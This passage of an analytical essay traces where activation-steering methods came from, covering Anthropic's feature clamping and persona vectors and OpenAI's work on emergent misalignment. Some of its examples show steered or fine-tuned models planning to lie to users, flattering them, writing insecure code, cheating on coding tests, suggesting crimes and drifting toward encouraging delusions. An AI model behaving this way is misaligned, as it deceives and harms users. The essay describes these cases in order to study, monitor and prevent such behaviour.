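All of this concerns what makes the feature fire. To find out what the feature does, Templeton and colleagues clamped it. As the model processes a text, their software takes the residual stream $x$ at the middle layer and splits it into the part the SAE can rebuild and the part it cannot:

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + \text{error}(x)$$

It then rebuilds the first part with one feature's strength fixed at a chosen value, adds the error back unchanged, and passes the result to the later layers. It does this at every token of every input, including the tokens of the user's question. The change to $x$ lies entirely along that feature's decoder vector.

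Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the bridge feature's maximum strength in the training data was 4. Clamping it to ten times its maximum sets it to 40 on every token. The SAE might have given it 3.5 on "Gate" and almost certainly 0 on "recipe", but clamping sets both to 40 and leaves the other features unchanged. The error term, the part of Sonnet's activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, is also kept. Without it, nobody could have told whether a change in the output came from the bridge feature or from the missing part.

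The researchers usually had to set features above the maximum value seen in the data to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, so a single feature has to be stronger to have the same effect alone. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically repeated one token indefinitely. An SAE never produces negative feature strengths, but the software can set them, which pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

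| Feature | Strength, as a multiple of its maximum | Change in Claude 3 Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | It identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | It mentioned a bridge where it otherwise did not |
| Unsafe code | 5 | It wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented a well-known saying |
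| Secrecy | 5 | Its written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | It revealed a word it would normally have claimed to forget |
| Dialogue and assistants | −2 | It dropped the assistant's manner and answered more like a person |

The best evidence that these were tests of interpretation comes from a feature that fires on many kinds of programming error. When the researchers strengthened it on correct code, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they made it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the fault. With a slightly different prompt it rewrote the code correctly, though this depended heavily on the wording. The researchers had based the feature's label on the texts that activate it, then intervened where it was inactive, so the agreement between the label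 and the steering results is informative. The examples were selected, however, and the team gave no success rate for features picked at random.

Anthropic opened Golden Gate Claude to the public for 24 hours that same week. When asked for a love story, the model told one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic said it wanted people to see what interpretability research could do. It stressed that it had neither added a system prompt telling Claude to pretend nor fine-tuned the model. It called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the activations. All of this is also true of ActAdd and CAA. In the announcement, Anthropic distinguished Golden Gate Claude from prompting and training but made no claim about other kinds of steering.

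### The differences Anthropic claims

In the paper, Templeton and colleagues compare their work with other steering work, name two main differences, and remark on their purpose.

Anthropic's researchers say that an SAE learns its features without supervision, whereas people who make steering vectors usually choose the target behaviour in advance. The learning is unsupervised, but picking one feature out of millions is less so. The researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature by typing the bridge's name. For other concepts, they wrote several prompts with the concept and several without it, and kept the features that fired only on the prompts with it. For unsafe code, they trained a classifier on labelled examples of secure and vulnerable programs. Anthropic's method therefore also uses contrasting examples, but to choose a direction from an existing list, whereas CAA uses them to produce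 the direction.

Learning features first helps when nobody knows which concept to look for. Asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed that it had, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in its input. Among the features active just before the answer, the team found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. A researcher using CAA would have had to guess beforehand that internal conflict was the concept to build contrasting pairs for.

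The other difference Anthropic claims is that Sonnet is much larger than the models people usually steer. Anthropic does not publish Sonnet's size, so outsiders cannot check how much larger it is, and Zou and colleagues had already read and steered models of up to 70 billion parameters. Size also has little bearing on where the method came from, because making a borrowed technique work on a commercial model would be just as impressive.

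The most useful remark for this case is Templeton and colleagues' statement that they wanted to establish that features have the causal effects their labels imply, not to improve steering for its own sake. Their experiments fit this aim. A team competing on steering would have had to compare its results with other methods, but they did so only in a small trial against vectors made from one or two examples. The pinning experiments of 2023, which came before Golden Gate Claude, show the same aim. Still, a team can borrow a technique for its own purpose, so the difference in aims makes independence more plausible but does not prove it.

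### A sentiment neuron from 2017

OpenAI researchers did something similar to fixing a feature's value six years before ActAdd, which is some evidence that Anthropic could have thought of it without ActAdd. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character. They used a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running state, in this case of 4,096 numbers.

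The researchers had not trained the network to recognize sentiment. But when they trained a simple classifier on the network's state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, the classifier relied mostly on a single unit. On a standard set of film reviews, that unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

They then set the unit to 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote its own reviews. With the unit at 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it wrote complaints about wasted money and broken products, though some of the negative reviews also contained favourable sentences.

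Radford and colleagues treated their sentiment neuron in very nearly the same way as Anthropic treated the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Their network learned the neuron without labels. They used labelled examples to identify it, then held it at a fixed value for the whole text to show that it affected the output. The main difference is that they were lucky to find sentiment in a single neuron. An SAE reduces the need for such luck, and researchers can treat any of its features the same way.

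Other researchers adopted the method well before 2023. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) used it to force the tone of fake reviews by replacing the sentiment neuron's output with +1 or −1. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) calls the intervention "clamping" the sentiment node, the word Anthropic used for its features five years later.

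The sentiment neuron is an in-house precedent only for OpenAI, but it also gives weaker support to the case for Anthropic. Anyone who worked on language models in 2023 could have known from it that holding an internal unit at a chosen value changes what a model writes, so a research team that wanted to test its features did not need to learn this from ActAdd.

### ActAdd's head start and the outside work on SAEs

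ActAdd had already been public for a year when Golden Gate Claude went online, and Templeton and colleagues discussed the literature on activation steering. They probably did not take their procedure from ActAdd, since clamping a learned feature on every token has little in common with adding the difference between two prompts at the start of the text. But ActAdd gave evidence that one can push the residual stream of a deep language model far outside its normal range and still get readable text about the intended subject. Neither the sentiment neuron nor the one-layer experiments had shown that. The papers don't show whether this evidence gave anyone at Anthropic the confidence to try something similar.

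The outside work on SAEs is a more serious objection because it concerns the part of the method that Anthropic presents as its own. For *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and others, at organisations including EleutherAI and Apollo Research, trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their features were easier to interpret than individual neurons or PCA directions, judged by how well a language model could predict each one's activity from a short description. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

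They also edited activations through their features. In one experiment, the model had to complete sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The researchers replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa" in a copy of the sentence, ran the model on it, and saved the strength of every feature. Then they ran the original sentence, set a selected group of features to the saved strengths, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. They added only the difference in strength along each feature's direction, so whatever the SAE failed to rebuild stayed as it was. They needed to change fewer directions, and by smaller amounts, than with PCA to get equally close.

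This is the same operation that Anthropic applied to Claude, apart from the source of the new values. Cunningham and others took their values from another sentence and looked at the prediction of one word, while Anthropic set values that no sentence would produce and let the model write freely. But eight months before *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Cunningham and others had already set feature strengths in the residual stream of a multi-layer model while leaving the SAE's error in place. In this respect their work is closer to Golden Gate Claude than Anthropic's own one-layer paper is. They also wrote in their abstract that they hoped the method would make models more steerable.

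The use of the residual stream points the same way. Bricken and colleagues had worked on neurons, and they mention outside researchers who had already moved SAEs to the residual stream. When Anthropic made the same move for Claude 3 Sonnet, Hoagy Cunningham tested whether it would work. He was first author of the outside paper and had by then joined Anthropic.

Anthropic can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that its own paper on superposition prompted the outside work. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Lee Sharkey's group was the first to concentrate on SAEs, while Anthropic was still exploring them as one option among several. The claim that Anthropic reached feature steering through its own interpretability programme is therefore well supported for the motive, the pinning test and the scaling up, but not for SAEs as a tool, which Anthropic developed alongside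 outside researchers and partly with their help.

### The test on social bias

Golden Gate Claude rested on a few striking examples. Anthropic tested feature steering more systematically in *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024). The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet connected with social bias and political views, and steered each at strengths between −20 and 20. At every setting they measured general and biomedical knowledge, bias on the standard BBQ question set, and the model's chosen answers on abortion and immigration.

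At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its abilities, and beyond that its accuracy dropped sharply. The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. If these strengths use the same unit as the May paper, the factor of ten that made Claude identify itself as a bridge was well outside that range.

Within the safe range, steering a feature often had the effect its label suggested. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47%. (These seem to be percentage points, since Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to almost zero as a drop of 25%.) Two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine of BBQ's categories, and the second did so without lowering accuracy.

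But the side effects were large. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, though it does not particularly fire on texts about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature increased them by 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature fires do not reliably predict how it changes the output. That weakens the reasoning behind the May experiments, which had treated agreement between a feature's contexts and its effects as evidence that its label was right, and it makes "surgical" a poor description. A preliminary comparison also found that prompting was about as precise as steering.

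The researchers did not test any outside steering method alongside their own, so their results cannot show whether CAA would have done better or worse. Their ideas for future work are better evidence of where their method came from. They note that steering the user's question as well as the answer may have blurred their results, and suggest steering only the answer, which CAA had done since December 2023. They also propose removing a direction by projection, one of three operations Zou and colleagues had tested in October 2023. If the researchers had taken their procedure from either paper, they probably would not have listed these ideas as things still to try.

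## The case that persona vectors apply an outside method

For the persona vectors that Anthropic announced in August 2025, the researchers computed each vector as a difference of means rather than taking it from a sparse autoencoder. Outside groups had been doing this with language models since 2023, so persona vectors are the best evidence for the view that the labs took their steering methods from outside research. This account relies on Anthropic's announcement, press reports and later papers, not on the persona vectors paper itself.

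### From a description to a direction

The user supplies a trait's name, such as "evil", and a plain-language description of it. Software then writes pairs of opposing system prompts. VentureBeat gives the example of telling a model that it is an evil AI or that it is a helpful one. The software also writes questions meant to bring out the trait, and the model answers them under both kinds of prompt.

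Models do not always follow such instructions, so the answers need checking. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) repeats the procedure and describes this step. A second language model judges every answer, and the researchers keep only those that fit the prompt. They then run the original model over the two sets of answers and take the difference between the mean activations over all answer tokens, giving one vector per layer.

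To check that the vectors did what their names suggested, Anthropic used them to steer Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the "evil" vector added, the models talked about unethical acts, and with the "sycophancy" vector they flattered the user. An illustration in The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* shows the "hallucination" vector producing a recipe for Martian soup. The researchers focused mainly on these three traits but also ran some experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

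### The steps beside those of CAA

Sycophancy and hallucination are also among the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues steered with CAA, and the demonstrations look alike. Their hallucination vector produced "book tacos". Their sycophancy vector made Llama 2 praise a user's plan to eat only dessert at every meal, and subtracting it made the model object that desserts are unhealthy. The procedures partly match.

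| Step | CAA | Persona vectors | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The researchers name a behaviour | The researchers name and describe a trait | Yes |
| Creating a contrast | Two copies of a question with opposite answer letters | Opposing system prompts before the same questions | No |
| Getting the text | People or GPT-4 write the questions, and the researchers add the letters | The model writes its own answers, and a second model checks them | No |
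| Recording activations | At the answer letter | At every token of the answer | No |
| Computing the vector | Average of the differences | Difference of the averages | Yes |
| Steering | Add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream | Add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream | Yes |

The row on computing the vector describes one calculation done in two orders. For $n$ pairs of activations $a_i$ and $b_i$,

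$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i) = \bar{a} - \bar{b}$$

Suppose one activation value is 5 and 3 on two examples with the trait, and 1 and 2 on their partners without it. Averaging the differences within each pair gives 2.5, and so does subtracting the second group's average from the first's. The two results can differ only if the groups differ in size, which may happen in Anthropic's procedure when the judge rejects more answers from one group than from the other.

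The other differences affect what ends up in the vector. The two texts in a CAA pair differ by a single letter, whereas answers from an evil and a helpful assistant can differ in length, vocabulary and subject. The persona vector method therefore relies on averaging over many answers to remove whatever is unrelated to the trait. The advantage is that the vector comes from free text, the kind of output people want to control. CAA's multiple-choice scores had been a poor guide to its effect on such text.

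Even the steps that depart from CAA have outside precedents. In their honesty experiments, Zou and colleagues had used opposing instructions and taken activations from every token of the answer, though they supplied the answers themselves.

Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, came closer still, eight months before Anthropic's announcement. They wrote system prompts for 179 personality traits, such as one telling the model it was deeply introverted, and gave them to a version of Llama 3 8B. They recorded its activations at layer 18 and subtracted the average for neutral prompts from the average for each trait. When steered to be shy, the model stammered while giving advice on entering a new market. They name CAA as an inspiration.

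Their method differs from Anthropic's in some details. They compared each trait with neutral behaviour, not with its opposite, and they steered by resetting the activation's strength along the direction to a multiple of its average on the trait examples. A multiple of 1.3 to 1.4 worked, but higher multiples garbled the text. The paper shows that people outside the labs had already applied CAA's subtraction to personality by the end of 2024, though nothing here indicates that Anthropic's researchers had read it.

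### The reply that the uses are new

One can accept all this and still credit Anthropic with the uses it found for the vectors. Anthropic does not claim the subtraction as its own, and writes that it built on "prior research in the field" to extract the vectors. It emphasizes automating the procedure and what can be done with a vector afterwards.

The Decoder instead linked persona vectors to Anthropic's earlier Golden Gate Bridge feature. Both projects treat a concept as a pattern of activations, but the bridge direction was found with an SAE, so this link does not explain where the persona vector procedure came from.

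Anthropic automated more of the process than Panickssery and colleagues did. They had used GPT-4 to write the questions for hallucination and refusal, but took most of their other questions from existing test sets. Anthropic's software needs only a description of a trait, so a user can try a new one without first finding or writing a dataset.

For monitoring, Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how strongly each one activated the persona vector. The vector activated before the model answered, so it predicted the persona the model would adopt. Anthropic proposes the same measurement for long conversations and across stages of training. Zou and colleagues had already read traits from activations in 2023, using their reading vectors as monitors. Anthropic extended this to character traits and to changes over time.

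Persona vectors can also flag training data. The researchers devised a score, the "projection difference", that estimates how much a training example would strengthen a trait. They tested it by fine-tuning models on high-scoring, random and low-scoring examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and models trained on the low-scoring examples typically showed less.

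The pattern held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait, so the score detects something a reader of the text would miss. For instance, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and examples in which the model answered an underspecified question encouraged hallucination.

### Steering during training

The most unusual use of persona vectors is preventative steering, Anthropic's term for adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then removing it afterwards, so that the model does not acquire the trait. Anthropic created datasets that give a model unwanted traits, including one of wrong answers to mathematics problems that made models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate. Preventative steering kept the model's behaviour good with little or no loss on MMLU, a standard test of general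 knowledge. Subtracting the vector after training, whenever the model writes, reversed the change in character but made the model less capable.

Anthropic compares adding the vector during training to a vaccine. It says training normally changes a model's personality to fit the data, and if the vector already supplies that change, training alters the weights less to produce it.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested the method on a more ordinary problem as part of the same Anthropic programme. They taught Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training period, which they suspected would also make it hallucinate more, since new facts and made-up ones would be equally unfamiliar to it. This training raised its accuracy on questions about the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Steering the trained model to suppress the extra hallucination reduced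 accuracy to 37%, while preventative steering kept hallucination equally low with accuracy at 79%.

The idea behind preventative steering is older than persona vectors. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, started from the rule that governs fine-tuning:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its error, so the weights barely change if the model already predicts the harmful answers in the data. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small set of extra parameters to Llama 2 7B Chat and trained them on 100 harmful examples until the model behaved harmfully. They switched these parameters on while fine-tuning the rest of the model and off afterwards.

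After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, 55% of the model's answers to harmful requests received the worst rating. With the extra parameters the figure was 0%, and the MMLU score was almost the same (45.85 against 46.04). The model could still learn useful material mixed in with the harmful examples.

The "security vectors" of Zhou and colleagues are changes to the network's weights, not directions in activation space, and they need their own training run. Anthropic's method replaces them with a difference of means. LoRRA, the training method of Zou and colleagues, also brought steering into training, but it trains the weights to reproduce the effect of steering, whereas preventative steering is meant to keep that effect out of them. The reply that the uses are new is therefore stronger for preventative steering than for monitoring, although outsiders had published the central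 idea of preventative steering first. The intervention itself is ordinary activation steering, and Grant and colleagues describe it that way, citing ActAdd.

### Why it works, and what MMLU misses

Grant and colleagues also tested the explanation. They compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the bad trait during training and leaves it out afterwards. After fine-tuning on strongly evil answers, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil. Inoculation prompts reduced the score to 31.6, and steering with the evil vector reduced it to 33.3. The reduction depended on the vector's direction, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

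The results suggest that adding the evil vector during training shifts the model's activations too far, and that training corrects for this. Training pushed the activations further along the evil direction when the model was unprotected, but pushed them back when the vector was added. The vector could also raise the model's prediction error on the evil training text at the strengths that protected the model, whereas inoculation prompts lowered it. If the vector only supplied the shift that the data would otherwise cause, the error should have fallen.

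Overshooting would also explain why preventative steering can remove a trait a model already has. When the researchers continued training an already evil model on evil data, it ended 61 points less evil with the vector than without it, while their inoculation prompts made a difference of 0.7 points. The reversed push is only part of the explanation, since removing it weakened the protection but did not eliminate it.

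The protection can also stop a model from learning harmless habits, an effect that MMLU does not measure. In one experiment the evil answers were all in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. After training without protection, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. With the evil vector on, 50.8% was, and stronger steering blocked both the evil and the capitals almost completely.

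In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for another hidden effect, a change in how willing a model is to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination while steering them with the hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table gives the rate at which the models complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

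| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector thus changed refusal far more than hallucination, the trait it was meant to control. The side effect made the models safer, probably because the hallucination data had weakened their refusals and steering counteracted this. Steering with the sycophancy vector had smaller effects that differed between tests. On Llama, it raised harmful compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered it on another test.

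MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, so none of this would have shown up in them. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi had steered all of them, which may be why so much hallucination remained.

### Later work on the assistant's character

Anthropic's later research on how a model keeps its usual character uses the same subtraction. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extended persona vectors from traits to 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. The researchers gave three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, five system prompts for each role and 240 questions, then averaged the activations over the answers that took on the role. PCA on these role vectors showed that the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the model's normal assistant.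 The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average over the roles.

The researchers used the axis to track models during conversations with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In some cases they went on to encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts.

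To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a floor $\tau$ on how far along the axis the activation $h$ must lie:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the floor is 5 and the axis $v$ has length one, an activation at 3 along the axis moves up to 5, and one at 7 stays where it is. In the two models for which Lu and colleagues report results, this "activation capping" cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Unlike CAA, it doesn't change a model's activations while the model behaves normally. Lu and colleagues nevertheless present it as an adaptation of earlier steering work, including ActAdd and CAA.

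Other researchers have found directions for character more useful for observing a model than for controlling it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) computes directions for the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions in psychology. These directions could detect personality in the activations, but explicit instructions in the prompt consistently overrode them during steering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds persona vectors in models still in their initial training, and warns that stronger steering can make the text less coherent.

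*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) proposes treating persona vectors as a map of what training has encouraged or suppressed, rather than as controls for adjusting behavior. It also reports that the standard procedure fails to extract some directions, though the researchers recovered one by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model. The procedure needs answers in which the model displays the trait, so a model that refuses to play the part probably produces too few to average. Allbert and colleagues had used a model without the usual safety restrictions so that they could study traits that models usually refuse to display. CAA avoids the problem because researchers add the answer letter themselves, so the model never has to agree to write it.

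## The case that OpenAI's misaligned-persona features combine inside and outside work

Persona vectors have an obvious outside counterpart in CAA, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has none because its parts have different origins. People outside OpenAI discovered the behaviour it explains. OpenAI trained the SAE, adapted a method Anthropic researchers had proposed for comparing two models, and steered by simply adding a vector. (Anthropic counts as outside here because the question is what OpenAI took from others.) The case for calling this a combination is that nobody had published all of these parts together before OpenAI did in June 2025. Wang and colleagues later presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

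### The behaviour OpenAI set out to explain

Jan Betley and others reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley's team observed this in 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The apparent intent behind the examples therefore seems to matter more than the code.

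OpenAI credits this study in its announcement, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). OpenAI also took its 44 test questions from Betley and others but graded the answers more strictly.

OpenAI's own contribution was to show how widely the behaviour occurs. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

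OpenAI's researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than thousands of written answers. From this they inferred that training was perhaps drawing on something the model already represented. If so, an SAE trained on the original model is a sensible place to look for it.

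### The autoencoder and the comparison of models

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. The SAE has 2.1 million latents and uses a design called TopK, which keeps the 64 strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, whereas Anthropic's SAEs penalised every active feature. For the settings, the researchers refer to a 2024 paper by Leo Gao and others at OpenAI.

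OpenAI built the SAE itself, although outside researchers had helped develop the general method. OpenAI also relied on a finding from Google DeepMind that an SAE trained on a base model still works on the chat version.

The model diffing came from elsewhere. In 2024 Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic had proposed taking an SAE of the original model, training it further on activations connected with the fine-tuning, and checking which latents changed most. Wang and colleagues name this line of work as their inspiration, but they left the SAE unchanged. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and measured how much the average strength of each latent $i$ rose:

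$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

If one latent's average activation rises from 0.2 to 1.1 after fine-tuning and another's rises from 3.0 to 3.1, the first ranks higher because it rose more, even though its average is still lower. The calculation is a difference of means, like CAA's, but it compares two models on the same prompts, whereas CAA compares two sets of texts in one model. It also ranks directions the SAE already contains rather than creating a new one.

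Using one fixed SAE for both models works only if fine-tuning leaves their internals largely similar. Wang and colleagues say longer training might call for crosscoders, an SAE variant that learns one set of features for several models. Anthropic researchers had also introduced crosscoders.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The researchers averaged each latent's strength over every token of the test conversations except the system message. They repeated this for nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, then ranked the latents by their average rise and kept the top 1,000 for the next stage. A latent's number is its place in this ranking, so the "toxic persona" latent, #10, had the tenth-largest rise.

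The researchers then steered the model to test whether these latents affected its behaviour, adding a multiple of each latent's decoder vector to the residual stream at every token. Unlike the clamping in Golden Gate Claude, this adds the same amount however active the latent already is, as ActAdd and CAA do with their vectors.

Wang and colleagues set steering strength relative to the typical size of the model's activations. They first steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidate latents at a strength of 0.4, which in their experience changed behaviour without badly degrading the text. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Without this limit, a latent could score well merely because they had steered strongly enough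 to break the model.

Ten latents remained. Three directly concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and sarcasm in fiction, and a fourth covers sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not more false facts, whereas a latent for satire led to factual errors.

Unlike real auditors, the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that drew it out. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the ranking using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, so an auditor using the ranking would have noticed them. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000.

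### What the toxic persona latent did

When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o up along the toxic persona latent, it answered like a comically evil character. Offered one wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". According to OpenAI, steering down almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

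The label "persona" is based on the texts that activate the latent. In pre-training data, these are mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi fighter pilot joking about attacks on civilians. In chat data, the latent is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. The latent's peak strength separated these role-play prompts from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

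The latent's rise also perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones in OpenAI's main comparison. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had chosen the latent for rising in nine of those misaligned models. Its behaviour on mixed data is better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

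This latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive than a model trained on honest solutions. OpenAI therefore proposes using such latents as an early warning during training.

Another experiment helps explain why training on bad advice strengthens the latent. The researchers steered GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, without any fine-tuning, and measured how well it predicted each dataset. Its error fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the latent is therefore one way for training to reduce the error on bad advice. Because the same latent affects many kinds of answer, the model also changes well beyond the subject of the training data.

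Reversing the process took little effort. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%.

### The same behaviour without an autoencoder

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others studied the same phenomenon at the same time, with a method much closer to CAA. (Edward Turner is not the Alexander Turner of ActAdd.) According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's group took a misaligned fine-tuned model and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Steering the original model with the resulting vector made it misaligned. Removing the vector from several misaligned models made them more aligned.

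These are the two main effects that OpenAI obtained with the toxic persona latent, and Soligo's group obtained them without an SAE. The outside tools available in mid-2025 were therefore enough to both increase and reduce emergent misalignment. OpenAI's SAE added a set of separate directions that existed before fine-tuning and that people could interpret from the texts that activate them. Wang and colleagues also say that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler representation engineering would have.

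Soligo and others argued that models trained on different kinds of bad advice converge on nearly the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in the University of Chicago paper *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Between bad medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04.

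Li and colleagues then removed directions from the medical model, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. OpenAI had also found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of latents, although it increased the activation of the toxic persona latent as well. Li and colleagues did not test SAE latents, so their result does not show whether OpenAI's features would fail to transfer in the same way.

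They also object to the persona explanation. In the model before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each test question lay from the centre of the training data. The closer a question was to the centre, the more evil the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Emergent misalignment is therefore unlikely to be a complete switch to an evil character. OpenAI's steering results can still hold, since a latent may influence many answers without completely changing the model's character.

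Other work supports a shared mechanism, at least among kinds of bad advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They computed a difference of means for each version and identified the attention heads that contributed most to it. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions. When they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. The test used only nine questions, and none of the datasets contained code, where Li and colleagues found that the directions diverged.

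Nadaf tested OpenAI's supposition that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. From the differences in activations he extracted a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Projecting these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

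This fits OpenAI's account but leaves two gaps. Qwen had already been trained as an assistant, so the structure need not come from pre-training. Projecting the directions out also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so the method may have blocked more than a persona.

### OpenAI's follow-up work

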